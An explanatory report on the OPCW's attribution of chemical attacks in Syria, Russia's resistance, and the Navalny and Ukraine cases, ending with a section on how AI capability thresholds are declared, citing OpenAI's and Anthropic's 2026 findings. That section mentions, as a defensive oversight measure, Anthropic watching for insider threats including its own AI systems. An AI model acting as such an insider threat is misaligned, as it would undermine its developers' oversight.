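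Several governments that had opposed or doubted creating the team were now willing to act on its findings. Botswana and the Philippines, which had voted against the June 2018 decision, now voted for suspension, as did Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador and Uruguay, which had abstained. India and South Africa had voted against the decision and now abstained. Six supporters of the decision, including Mexico and Nigeria, also abstained, although none voted against suspension. The Trench, which compared the two votes, cautions that the figures do not explain why governments changed position.

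Under the OPCW's 2021 decision, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons*, Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Council, stand for election to the Council, or hold office in any OPCW body. It remained a State Party with all its obligations, including the duties to admit inspectors and destroy its weapons. Abdulghany points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents. Members had good reason to keep Syria in the treaty, since a state outside it would have had no obligations to the inspectors under the Convention.

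Syria had attended the Council in 2020 only as an observer, so all it lost immediately was one of 193 votes in the Conference. The Algemeiner's *Syria Loses Chemical Weapons Watchdog Voting Rights After Poison Gas Findings* (2021) called the measure "largely symbolic", though it sent a political signal. Britain's ambassador, Joanna Roper, described it as "a measured response". Syria's delegate, Rania Alrifaiy, urged members to reject "fabricated allegations".

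In the decision, governments also adopted the team's findings as their own judgement. The team had found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian aircraft dropped sarin and chlorine on Ltamenah. The Conference condemned those attacks and added that Syria's use of chemical weapons "by direct implication, establishes" that it had not declared and destroyed all of them. "Reasonable grounds" alone cannot support a word as strong as "establishes", although members also had the Secretariat's long-standing doubts about Syria's declaration.

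Syria could recover its rights once the Director-General reported that the country had completed all the measures set in July 2020. The Assad government never came close to completing them, and in November 2023 the Director-General was still reporting that it had completed none.

### Export restrictions and an appeal to the UN

On 30 November 2023 the Conference used Article XII(3) for the first time. This clause lets it recommend collective measures to its members in response to activities that may seriously damage the Convention's purpose. The decision had 48 sponsors (OPCW, 2023) and passed by 69 votes to 10, with 45 abstentions, according to The Republic's *Members of global chemical weapons watchdog vote to keep Syria from getting poison gas materials*.

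In *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use and the Threat of Future Use* (2023), the OPCW's Conference recommended that members stop supplying Syria with listed chemical ingredients, and with equipment and technology that can serve both civilian industry and weapons production. It also recommended that they restrict other transfers that might help a weapons programme, including means of delivery, and assist criminal investigations as far as possible. But members were to do all this "in accordance with national laws", and Article XII(3) allows the Conference only to recommend, so a government that kept trading with Syria broke no new obligation.

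One paragraph also applies to states other than Syria. If the OPCW identifies any other State Party as responsible for a chemical attack, the Director-General must report to the Council what is known about transfers of controlled chemicals to that state. The consequence is modest, but it follows from the finding without another vote.

| Conference decision | For | Against | Abstaining | Share of votes for and against |
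|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, June 2018 | 82 | 24 | 26 or 27 | 77.4% |
| Suspension, April 2021 | 87 | 15 | 34 | 85.3% |
| Collective measures, November 2023 | 69 | 10 | 45 | 87.3% |

The majority's share rose each time, but in 2023 only 69 governments, just over a third of the membership, voted for the measures. Both opposition and active support had shrunk. Because the rule ignores abstentions, the Conference could keep acting while more governments declined to take sides. That matters more for trade restrictions, which work only if governments apply them, than for a suspension, which takes effect as soon as the Conference adopts it.

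The last step, under Article XII(4), is for the Conference to bring a particularly grave case to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Conference did so in the same decision and urged both bodies to act. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Rebukes Syria's Chemical Weapons Program* had anticipated this step in 2020 and noted that the Security Council could impose heavier penalties. Despite its warning in resolution 2118, the Security Council imposed no such penalties on Assad's government. The June decision had removed Russia's veto over the finding, but Russia could still veto binding sanctions.

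### Prosecutors and national sanctions

A finding by the team can help a prosecutor open a case. The Trench notes that the team's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is also enough for the International Criminal Court to issue an arrest warrant, though a conviction needs stronger proof. That court had no jurisdiction over Syria, so the evidence has gone through the UN's evidence-gathering body for Syria towards other courts.

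*Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3*, the OPCW Director-General's March 2026 report, describes how the Secretariat reviews its files for material to transfer, applies its confidentiality rules, and protects witnesses' identifying details in line with the consent they gave. The Director-General mentions no resulting trial or conviction. The team's most direct contribution to justice may be the testimony and samples it preserved, because a court would need to test that evidence itself and could not simply adopt the team's conclusion.

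Governments could impose national sanctions without the team's findings, as France did in January 2018, more than two years before the first report. The findings and the 2023 decision gave other governments a multilateral basis for similar restrictions, which could help those reluctant to rely on French or American intelligence.

### What attribution achieved while Assad ruled

Attribution failed to change Syria's behaviour towards the OPCW. The government declared nothing in response, kept the team out, and tolerated the loss of its vote for more than three and a half years. In 2013 it had joined the Convention and given up its declared stockpile under threat of American and French attack, but no comparable threat backed the 2020 deadline.

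It is harder to judge whether attribution deterred further attacks. The Trench puts the number of Syrian chemical attacks between 2014 and 2018 at more than 300, and every attack in the team's five reports took place before the June decision. Attacks did decline, but the decline began before the team had named anyone. The United States, Britain and France had also bombed Syrian sites in April 2018, and by then Assad was winning the war. Any of these could explain the decline. Investigators are still examining an alleged attack at Tallet al-Kbayneh in May 2019, so there may have been attacks after 2018.

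The team's slow pace cannot have helped. By early 2026 it had reported on only seven of the about 33 incidents within its mandate.

The more lasting result was that Syria could not get the case closed. Since 2016 the Council had kept the elimination of Syria's programme on the agenda of every regular session, and after 2021 Syria's rights depended on a full account of its weapons. Attribution was only part of the reason, because the OPCW's separate Declaration Assessment Team had been questioning Syria's declaration since 2014. But the Ltamenah finding gave members a reason to penalise Syria over those questions.

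### Inspectors gain access

Assad fled in December 2024. On 8 February 2025 the Director-General met the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in Damascus. He brought a member of the attribution team, the first to enter Syria. The new authorities accepted all the OPCW's mandates, including attribution. The Secretariat established a continuous presence in the country that October.

By March 2026, OPCW staff had visited eight undeclared locations that might have belonged to Syria's chemical weapons programme and had taken 15 samples at three of them. Former Syrian weapons experts told them more about what the old government had concealed. The Secretariat then began to reassess the whole programme. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that the Assad government had declared 26 locations and that the OPCW suspected about 100 more.

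*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the OPCW interrupted its work and evacuated its team on 17 March, after the American and Israeli war against Iran began. Israel had also bombed chemical weapons sites in Syria after Assad's fall, to keep their contents from what its foreign minister called "radicals". Those strikes may have destroyed evidence along with weapons. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, cited them as one reason he did not expect his country ever to produce a completely accurate declaration.

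In May 2026 inspectors found a cache of undeclared weapons. Newsday mentions dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, and the later official count of aerial bombs was 42. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council on 4 June that some of the rockets were of the type that had carried sarin into Ghouta in 2013. Syria's UN ambassador said his government had by then arranged 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

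The OPCW's (2026) monthly report of 24 May still recorded that the Secretariat had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared. The Secretariat had already reported this in July 2018, while the Assad government was hiding other parts of its programme. This shows the limit of a system that starts from what a state chooses to declare. On 15 June Syria amended its declaration to add facilities, materials, munitions and storage sites that the Assad government had left out.

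### Syria regains its vote

Syria still did not meet the 2021 decision's condition for restoring its rights. According to Abdulghany, 19 of the 26 issues the Secretariat had raised were still unresolved on 29 June 2026. The members had already prepared a way around the condition.

In October 2025 the Council adopted a proposal from Qatar on faster destruction of any remaining weapons and encouraged the Conference to reconsider the suspension if progress continued. On 28 November the Conference authorised the Council to restore Syria's rights, "taking into account any progress made", so Syria would not have to wait for the next annual session of the Conference. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) does not require Syria to complete the measures of 2020 first. On 9 July 2026 the Council restored the rights by consensus, on a draft that Qatar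 and 66 other states had sponsored. The same day it approved arrangements to verify storage sites at Al Qutayfah and Homs and the destruction of weapons at Al Qutayfah.

The members had substituted their own political judgement for a test that the Director-General was to apply. They had sound reasons. The suspension was meant to make Syria cooperate, and Syria was cooperating. If Katoub is right that a perfect declaration is impossible, the original condition would have punished the new government indefinitely for what its enemies had hidden. Restoring the vote also did not release Syria from any of its duties, and the unresolved issues remain on the Council's agenda.

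The decision makes the next such condition less credible. The Conference stated that it set no precedent, but another suspended state that offers access without full disclosure can still cite it when asking for the same treatment.

The Conference met again from 23 to 27 November 2026. Sabrina Dallafior, the new Director-General, told it that inspectors had verified the destruction of the 42 bombs in August, the first destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. This account comes from the Syrian state news agency's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), and Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) confirms that the bombs were destroyed. In early November, four months after Syria got its vote back, a team had also identified what it believed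 to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons, Dallafior said.

Syria's emergencies minister, Raed al-Saleh, told the same session that his country had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to another state agency article, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026). Ibrahim's report of Dallafior's speech mentions only bombs, so it is unclear whether the minister was describing a separate operation.

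### Hidden stocks and particular attacks

The discoveries confirmed that OPCW staff had been right for years in maintaining that Syria's declaration was incomplete. The new government has an interest in discrediting Assad, but the evidence does not depend on its word, because the Secretariat helped find the bombs and verified their destruction. The claim that Syria had surrendered its whole programme by 2014 is therefore false, and can no longer support the argument that Syria could not have used sarin in 2017.

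The discovery of hidden weapons makes the findings about Ltamenah more believable but doesn't prove them. In 2021 the Conference reasoned that if Syria had dropped sarin, it must have kept some or kept the means to make it. The discovery confirms that conclusion, but a government can hide weapons without having used them in a particular attack. The evidence that a Syrian Su-22 dropped sarin bombs on 24 and 30 March 2017 is still the chemical match, the munition fragments and the other material in the team's report.

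The bombs could add to that evidence if they proved to be M4000s, the model the team identified at Ltamenah. Chemical comparison may be impossible. Abdulghany describes the weapons due for destruction at Al Qutayfah as Category 3, the Convention's class for unfilled munitions and specialised equipment. If the 42 bombs were in that category, they contained no sarin to test. Newsday reports that the plans for the site also covered materials for making a nerve agent, and chemists might learn more from those.

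The discoveries have little bearing on most of the team's cases. Four of the six attacks it attributed to Syrian forces involved chlorine, which Syria could buy legally, without a secret programme. Hidden sarin munitions are not evidence of who dropped chlorine cylinders on Saraqib, Douma or Kafr Zeita, and they do not resolve the former inspectors' objections about Douma.

The rockets are most relevant to the Ghouta attack, which the team has no mandate to investigate because it happened before the Fact-Finding Mission existed. Rockets of the same type in the Assad government's undeclared stores make it harder to blame the opposition, though a matching type does not show who fired the rockets that hit Ghouta.

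Better evidence about particular attacks would have to come from orders, flight logs and the people who served at the airbases. The Secretariat has asked Damascus for military logs, daily reports and flight records that may be relevant to its investigations. In December 2025 it also asked for anything that might identify the perpetrators in the remaining incidents on the team's list. The first records to arrive, from Hama airbase, did not list the flight the team was looking for, so the archives may complicate some of its findings as well as support others.

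## How Russia resisted, and what happened when it was accused

After June 2018, Russia could no longer stop the OPCW from naming those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. But it could still try to cut off funding for this work, and it could block any text that required consensus.

### The fight over the budget

The Secretariat put the cost of attribution into its draft budget for 2019. That gave opponents of the June decision another chance to vote on it, this time under the Executive Council's stricter voting rule. In October 2018 the draft budget fell one vote short in the Council. McLeish reports that governments that had opposed the decision also opposed the budget lines that would pay for it. Russia offered its own draft on the budget, which won six votes.

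The Council only submits the budget and the Conference adopts it, so in November Russia faced the same voting rule under which it had lost in June. Russia and China first submitted a joint proposal, "Preserving the Integrity of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons", which would have had the Council convene a working group, open to all members, to review the plans for carrying out the June decision. The proposal would not have cancelled anything, which might have appealed to governments that had found the June session rushed, but it won only 30 votes. Iran and Russia then proposed three amendments to the budget and lost on each. According to Reuters' *Russia-Backed Move to Curb Powers of Chemical Weapons Watchdog Fails* (2018), members had usually passed the budget by consensus and were now voting on one for the first time.

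| Vote in 2018 | Body | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft budget for 2019 | Council, October | 27 | 5 | 8 | Failed by one vote |
| Russian draft on the budget | Council, October | 6 | 21 | 13 | Failed |
| Russian-Chinese review of the June decision | Conference, November | 30 | 82 | 31 | Failed |
| Budget for 2019 | Conference, November | 99 | 27 | 18 | Adopted |
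| Special fund for computer systems to support the June decision | Conference, November | 94 | 26 | 23 | Adopted |

Russia had contested the whole budget, which made it easier for governments that did not want to take sides over attribution to vote with Britain. Only three more governments voted against than in June.

In October 2025, the Council approved the budget for 2026 and 2027 by consensus. *110th Executive Council under German chairmanship* (2025), by Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW, describes this as the first such agreement since 2018. The consensus is weak evidence that Russia had relented, because Russia no longer had a seat on the Council by then.

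A year later the OPCW did run short of money, but mainly because of the United States, which had voted for the June decision. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that a quarter of the €83 million annual budget was missing in late November 2026, largely because Washington had not paid its full contribution. The Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December. Weapons destruction in Syria might also have to stop. A month earlier, Koblentz (2026) had warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

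Russia repeatedly forced votes on the budget but never stopped the work. The United States has disrupted the work by not paying, which requires no votes. A large contributor can do a lot of damage this way before it owes enough to lose its vote.

### Attacking the team and its findings

Russia does not recognise the Investigation and Identification Team. In October 2025 its ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that supporters had "pushed through" attribution by a vote, and said the team's activities had nothing to do with a professional investigation. He added in TASS's *OPCW's new 'blame office' undermines organization's credibility* that the mechanism bred distrust in the OPCW.

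Refusing to recognise the team has little legal effect, so Russia has also tried to persuade other governments that the findings are worthless. It gave one of the dissenting Douma inspectors a platform at the UN, and in 2020 it got 19 governments to support a statement on the team's first report.

Despite this campaign, the number of governments voting against Britain and its partners on Syria fell from 24 in 2018 to 10 in 2023. Abstentions rose over the same period, possibly because of Russia's arguments, fatigue with the subject, or a wish to stay out of a quarrel between great powers.

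Russian military intelligence, the GRU, had also prepared to hack into the OPCW's networks. McLeish quotes a letter in which the Dutch defence minister told her parliament that GRU officers had moved close to the OPCW's headquarters on 13 April 2018. They had equipment to intercept and manipulate Wi-Fi traffic. Dutch intelligence officers stopped them and escorted them out of the country the same day. The Secretariat found no evidence that the GRU had obtained any information.

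The operation took place six days after the attack on Douma and less than six weeks after the poisoning in Salisbury, while the OPCW was dealing with both cases. It was not retaliation for the June vote, which came more than two months later. After the Dutch government disclosed the operation in October, some governments, mostly Western, condemned it in the Council as an attack on the OPCW's integrity. Other members did not mention it in their published statements.

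### Blocking what needs consensus

About every five years, the members hold a Review Conference to assess how the Convention is working and set priorities. They try to agree on its final document by consensus, which still gives a determined minority real power.

The Review Conference of November 2018 opened the day after the budget vote. Britain argued that the purpose of attribution by the OPCW was to restore the taboo against chemical weapons, not to take sides between great powers. Russia called the June decision illegitimate and also wanted a "drastic revision" of the Fact-Finding Mission's terms of reference. Malaysia, which was not among the 24 states that opposed the decision in June, called it a "rushed job".

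A drafting committee met six times and agreed on many paragraphs, but not on those about attribution. McLeish cites an observer, Richard Guthrie, who saw three camps in the committee: supporters of the June decision, its opponents, and a quiet group that either had no strong view or saw no way to reconcile the two sides. The chair then proposed his own text, in which he acknowledged that the recent cases of chemical weapons use were still in dispute. When overnight talks showed that this would fail too, he issued it as his personal report. France read out a declaration for 57 states, and Russia read out one for 26. In the Russian declaration, the 26 states blamed the division on the politicisation of chemical weapons use and proposed exploring changes to the Conference's rules and procedures.

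The next Review Conference, in May 2023, also ended without an agreed document. *The CWC at 25*, an article written beforehand, had urged members to use the conference to make the team's work part of the OPCW's regular programme. It also predicted that the OPCW would have spare resources once the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile that year, and called for members to agree on how to use them.

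These failures left the OPCW without a shared plan, but they did not stop the investigators. The team's mandate comes from the June decision and its money from the budget, both of which a two-thirds majority can adopt. Russia could prevent members from endorsing attribution unanimously, which mattered for its legal argument that members had never agreed to it.

Russia's opponents could also exploit the need for consensus. In November 2018 the Conference suspended its annual session for nine days because members could not agree on the final report. Just before the suspension, the United States had proposed a footnote recording that some members did not recognise Palestine as a state. Members accepted a reworded report in a 14-minute meeting.

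### Whether Russia has moved to leave

After the June vote, Georgy Kalamanov, who led the Russian delegation, told reporters that the OPCW was like the Titanic, leaking and starting to sink. He said many of the countries on the losing side were beginning to think about how the OPCW would exist in future (The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy*). This sounded like a threat to leave, perhaps with other countries.

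Leaving the Convention is not legally difficult. Under Article XVI, a state may withdraw on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. But Russia has not withdrawn. More than eight years after the vote, it still sends delegations to The Hague, files complaints with the Secretariat and stands for election to the Executive Council.

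Russia has practical reasons to stay in the Convention. As a member, it can block any formal amendment on its own and answer accusations at OPCW meetings. The Convention also restricts trade in listed chemicals with states outside it, so leaving would hurt Russia's chemical industry. Withdrawal would end inspections of Russian plants, but many governments would take it as a sign that Russia had something to hide. It would not end the investigations in Syria, because the team's authority there comes from Syria's membership, not Russia's.

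### Losing a seat on the Council

Russia has lost four elections in a row to the Executive Council. TASS reported the earlier losses in *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat* and *Russia fails to get seat at OPCW Executive Council*, and Life.ru reported the 2026 loss in *Исполнительный совет ОЗХО вновь сформировали без участия России* (2026).

| Election | Elected from Eastern Europe | Votes for Russia |
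|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine | 65 (66 needed) |
| 2024 | Czechia (128), North Macedonia (86) | 56 |
| 2025 | Slovenia (122), Slovakia (107), Ukraine | 51 |
| 2026 | Poland (117), Estonia (111) | 46 |

TASS names only two winners for 2025. *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW*, from Germany's Permanent Representation, adds Ukraine and reports that Armenia lost along with Russia. The German account is probably right, because members had filled three seats for two-year terms in 2023, and all three were due for election again.

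A single seat matters more in the Council than in the Conference. When Russia loses its seat, another Eastern European government takes it and will usually vote the other way. The October 2018 budget failed by one vote and would have passed if a supporter had held Russia's seat.

Tarabrin has objected to these results on principle. Before the 2024 vote, he argued that members should weigh fair geographical distribution and expertise in the chemical industry. He pointed out that Russia has almost 37% of the declared sites in Eastern Europe that the OPCW inspects, and that it has destroyed the world's largest chemical arsenal. Article VIII of the treaty gives him some support. It reserves five Council seats for Eastern Europe and provides that one should "as a rule" go to the state with the region's most significant chemical industry. The region's members are supposed to decide who fills these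 seats, but they could not agree on a list, so the whole Conference chose.

Tarabrin's complaint after the 2026 election is weaker. According to Telyashev (2026), in *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*, he objected that states with common military and political interests now held more than a third of the Council's seats, and that this allowed them to change how the Convention works. That share is enough to block a substantive decision, but adopting one takes 28 votes, so the bloc would still need support from governments outside it.

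Russia's resistance to attribution does not fully explain these defeats. Russia kept its seat for almost six years after the June vote and lost it only after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In July 2025 Ukraine (2025) asked the Council's members to ensure that Russia was not "rewarded with positions of influence", citing Russia's alleged use of chemicals in the war. Forty-six governments voted for Russia in 2026, but only ten had opposed the measures against Syria in 2023, so quite a few of the 46 must distinguish between Russia's place in the OPCW and its view of Syria.

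### Where the mandate stops

The June decision orders the Secretariat to attribute attacks in Syria only. In November 2018, Reuters expected members to extend the new team's powers later to cover attacks worldwide, but they have not done so.

Fernando Arias, then Director-General, explained the limit to the Conference on 27 November 2025, after several delegations had raised the subject. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), he recalled that the problem before members in 2018 had concerned "Syria, and only Syria". He said that letting the Secretariat set up teams to identify perpetrators in any country had been "out of the question" at the 2018 session. If members wanted an independent investigation of attacks elsewhere, the Council or the Conference would have to decide on it case by case.

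Until then, a state outside Syria can only ask under paragraph 20 for help with its own investigation. Arias described the result as a report by that state, with more legitimacy and credibility because of the Secretariat's technical support.

### Salisbury and Navalny

After two visits to Britain, the OPCW confirmed the nerve agent used in Salisbury but named nobody, and Russia denied Britain's accusation.

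The case did change the treaty's list of controlled chemicals, and Russia got part of what it wanted. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding the type of agent used in Salisbury, and Russia responded with its own proposals. *The CWC at 25* reports that in early 2019 the Council recommended the Western proposal and advised against the Russian ones. Russia objected to the first recommendation and Burundi to the second, which sent both to the Conference. Russia then revised its proposals, and in November 2019 the Conference adopted both sets. Members could still bargain with Russia over which chemicals to control while they were deadlocked over who had used them.

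In August 2020 the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell seriously ill on a flight within Russia. Russian doctors treated him before he was flown to Germany. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden, and two designated by the OPCW, identified a novichok, though not one that members had added to the treaty's list of controlled chemicals in 2019.

In this case Russia was both the suspect and the state where the attack had taken place, so the OPCW could help identify the culprit only if Russia asked. Russia proposed that the OPCW send experts, and Arias replied that a team was available at short notice, but the visit never happened. On 5 October 2021 Britain and 44 other members asked Russia to clarify four points under Article IX of the Convention, which lets states put formal questions to one another about compliance. Russia had told Britain to use this same procedure over Salisbury.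 It now replied quickly with a long set of documents that answered none of the four questions, and accused Britain, France, Germany and Sweden of misusing the Convention for political ends. Later that year 55 states asked again, with no more success.

Article IX obliges a state to answer within ten days, but Britain and its partners had no practical way to compel a useful answer. They could have demanded a challenge inspection in Russia, a tool no member has ever used. But after more than a year, inspectors would have had little hope of finding traces of a poison given to one man.

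Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. In a statement to the Council, Ukraine (2026) listed his "poisoning" in custody among Russia's violations of the Convention. The OPCW has not attributed the 2020 attack or his death to anyone.

### Russian forces near the attacks in Syria

The team can examine Russia's conduct in Syria because its mandate covers everyone directly or indirectly involved in an attack there. Its third report, on Douma, comes closest to implicating Russia. The team concluded that the helicopter used in the attack had taken off from Dumayr airbase, where Russian forces were stationed alongside the Syrian Tiger Forces. Only the Syrian and Russian air forces controlled the airspace over the town. But the team did not find that Russian personnel had taken part in the attack or had known that the cylinders held chlorine. The shared base makes it more likely that someone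 on the Russian side knew, but does not prove it.

Russia's accusers have sometimes gone further than this evidence allows. In its March 2026 statement, Ukraine said the chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita was "conducted with the support of Russian forces". Russia was certainly supporting Assad's war at the time, but in its report on Kafr Zeita the team found no information that any state other than Syria took part in the attack. *Enforcing Accountability for Violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an Ammon News opinion article supporting Ukraine, says that the Fact-Finding Mission and the Joint Investigative Mechanism extensively documented Moscow's complicity. But the Mission could not assign responsibility, and the Mechanism blamed only Syrian forces and the Islamic State.

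### Tear gas in Ukraine

The chemical at issue in Ukraine is mostly CS, a common tear gas. Police may use it to control riots, but the Convention forbids armies to use such agents as a method of warfare. The gas can drive soldiers out of their trenches and expose them to other weapons. Ukraine has documented more than 14,000 cases of Russian chemical use, according to UNN's *Украина передала странам — участницам Конвенции результаты расследования применения рф химических боеприпасов* (2026). Ammon News reports that more than 2,753 Ukrainian soldiers have sought treatment for symptoms.

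The OPCW issued three reports on samples from Ukraine, on 18 November 2024, 14 February 2025 and 20 June 2025. In the first, laboratories found CS gas in a grenade and in soil from the front line in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Ukrainian officials had handed the grenade and other evidence to the visiting team. The OPCW did not decide whether anyone had used the gas as a weapon or name anyone responsible.

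RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* set out what Ukraine could do next:

- It could put questions to Russia under Article IX, as Britain had over Navalny.
- It could ask for a formal investigation of alleged use. Inspectors would not necessarily have to visit the front, since they might supervise the sampling by video, as they had done in Libya in 2018.
- It could request assistance under Article X, which also triggers an investigation. The Council then decides by simple majority whether to give further aid.
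- The Director-General could create a fact-finding mission for Ukraine on his own authority, as his predecessor had for Syria.
- Ukraine could use paragraph 20 of the June decision.

The last of these required no vote by members and no earlier finding that someone had used a chemical weapon. RUSI read it as allowing the attribution team itself to investigate at Ukraine's request. A year later, Arias described a narrower role, in which the Secretariat would support a Ukrainian inquiry.

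Ukraine followed the course Arias had described. It investigated one incident with technical help from the OPCW, and *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS*, from Ukrinform, reports that the Secretariat published the results at Ukraine's request on 17 November 2026. The fullest account is *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026), from the outlet Meanwhile in Ukraine. The investigators concluded that on 20 September 2024 a Mavic 3 drone dropped a Russian-made RG-Vo grenade containing CS on a border guards' observation post near the village of Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region. They attributed the attack to Russian forces, using physical evidence and digital material, including footage from a pro-Russian Telegram channel.

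The Secretariat examined how the Ukrainians had collected samples, handled the digital evidence and recorded who held each item, and found these procedures consistent with its own standards. That helps Ukraine's case, because critics often attack how evidence from a war zone was stored. But the Secretariat did not reach its own conclusion about who flew the drone. Ukraine is accusing the country that invaded it, so governments that distrust its motives still have no independent finding to rely on.

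Ukrainian prosecutors went further than the published investigation on 19 November, when they formally named Colonel Petr Popov, commander of Russia's 345th Air Assault Regiment, as a suspect. They allege that he planned and ordered the use of CS grenades, and that his troops dropped at least seven on the same border guard unit between September 2024 and January 2025. He has not been convicted, and Ukraine has little prospect of arresting him while he remains in Russia.

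Tarabrin dismissed the 79-page investigation as resting on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026). The post was a sensible target because the link to a Russian unit depends more on the digital material. The laboratories established that the chemical was CS, but a grenade's place of manufacture does not show who used it. The charge of fabrication also needs evidence, and if the post were false, the case would be weaker but would still have the grenade, the samples and the position of the two armies.

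The European Union and 34 governments urged Russia on 25 November to end its use of tear gas and similar agents in the war. Vivdych counts 35 countries that welcomed the investigation. Two years earlier, 59 countries had joined a statement on the subject, but the texts differ, so the numbers may not be comparable.

In principle the Conference could do for Ukraine what it did for Syria in 2018 and order the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators. If only those 59 countries voted in favour, the decision would pass with up to 29 against. More than 29 might well oppose it, since 46 governments still want Russia on the Council. A failed vote would be a victory for Russia, which may be one reason Ukraine has preferred a route that needs no vote. The drawbacks are that the inquiry took nearly 26 months from the attack to publication and covers only a single grenade.

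### Russia as the accuser

Russia denies using banned chemical munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. A Russian official cited about 40 notes to the OPCW on the subject over three years (Sputnik, *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：禁化武组织专家或于2027年访问俄罗斯*, 2026). In July 2026 Tarabrin told the Council that Ukrainian forces had used munitions with chloropicrin, a choking agent, in the Donetsk region on 6 January and 17 April. He also recalled earlier accusations that Ukrainian units had mined and blown up tanks of ammonia and acids (Aleshin, *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*, 2026). The OPCW has not confirmed these allegations.

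Tarabrin hopes that OPCW experts will visit Russia in 2027 to examine its evidence, and complains that some in the organisation don't want to send them because a visit might damage Ukraine's image as an innocent party. The Secretariat has good reason to go if the terms are proper. It helped Ukraine collect and test evidence, and refusing to do the same for Russia would support the charge of bias. A visit would also let it test Russia's accusations, which Russia has so far made mostly in diplomatic notes.

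Russia can ask the OPCW to establish whether someone used a chemical while still objecting to attribution. To get help naming the perpetrators, it would have to invoke paragraph 20 of a decision it calls illegitimate and claim that the attacks took place on its own territory. Most governments regard Donetsk as part of Ukraine, so the Director-General could not accept such a request without appearing to recognise Russia's annexation.

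## Who would declare that an AI threshold has been crossed

Governments disagreed over Syria and Ukraine about who had broken a ban that nearly all of them had accepted. They have no comparable ban on dangerous AI. If they negotiated one, they would have to agree on what to prohibit and who would decide whether an AI system had crossed the threshold.

A threshold finding is an official determination that an AI system has reached a capability that triggers consequences under an agreement. Suppose governments agreed that no company may release a model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Someone would have to test each new model, compare the results with the agreed description, and declare whether the model met it. The company's duty to withhold a model would begin when that model was declared to meet the description.

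As of early December 2026, no treaty known to be in force attaches consequences to a finding that an AI threshold has been crossed. Companies, evaluators and individual governments already make similar judgements, but each acts on its own authority.

### Companies judge their own models

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* that a model reaches this level when it can independently find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the software's makers do not yet know about) across many well-defended systems. OpenAI both wrote the definition and judged whether its model met it.

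On 10 November, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, declared in an amended filing for its planned public share sale that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner (2026) describes the test in Anthropic's policy in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The company must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

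Anthropic based its finding on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. According to a document dated the day before, Anthropic did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but considered this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the finding concerns the direction of the company's research and the assessment concerns a single model.

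A good reason to count expectations is that benchmark results come after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for them may notice an acceleration too late. Anthropic warned of this in its original filing of 26 October, and a week later added in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had already happened.

But outsiders can check an observation more easily than a forecast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the report's figures that the factor was 1.97. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

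METR could argue about that number because it had the data. The November finding depends on forecasts, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing some of them because, Anthropic said, confidential information could accelerate other developers. The filing also does not specify which future models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

An international body would find this even harder. The investigators of the Kafr Zeita attack could test the rust and paint on a gas cylinder. A finding about an unbuilt model would depend on forecasts, and a government that disliked the finding could produce its own forecasts.

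Anthropic's declaration had few immediate consequences. The company was still "evaluating the implications", and Zinner found no separate announcement on its news or policy pages. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work, watch for threats from insiders (including its own AI systems), and do more security research and more systematic safety testing. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A company that restrains itself alone may fall behind its competitors, which is a strong argument for companies or governments to agree on what must happen when a threshold is crossed.

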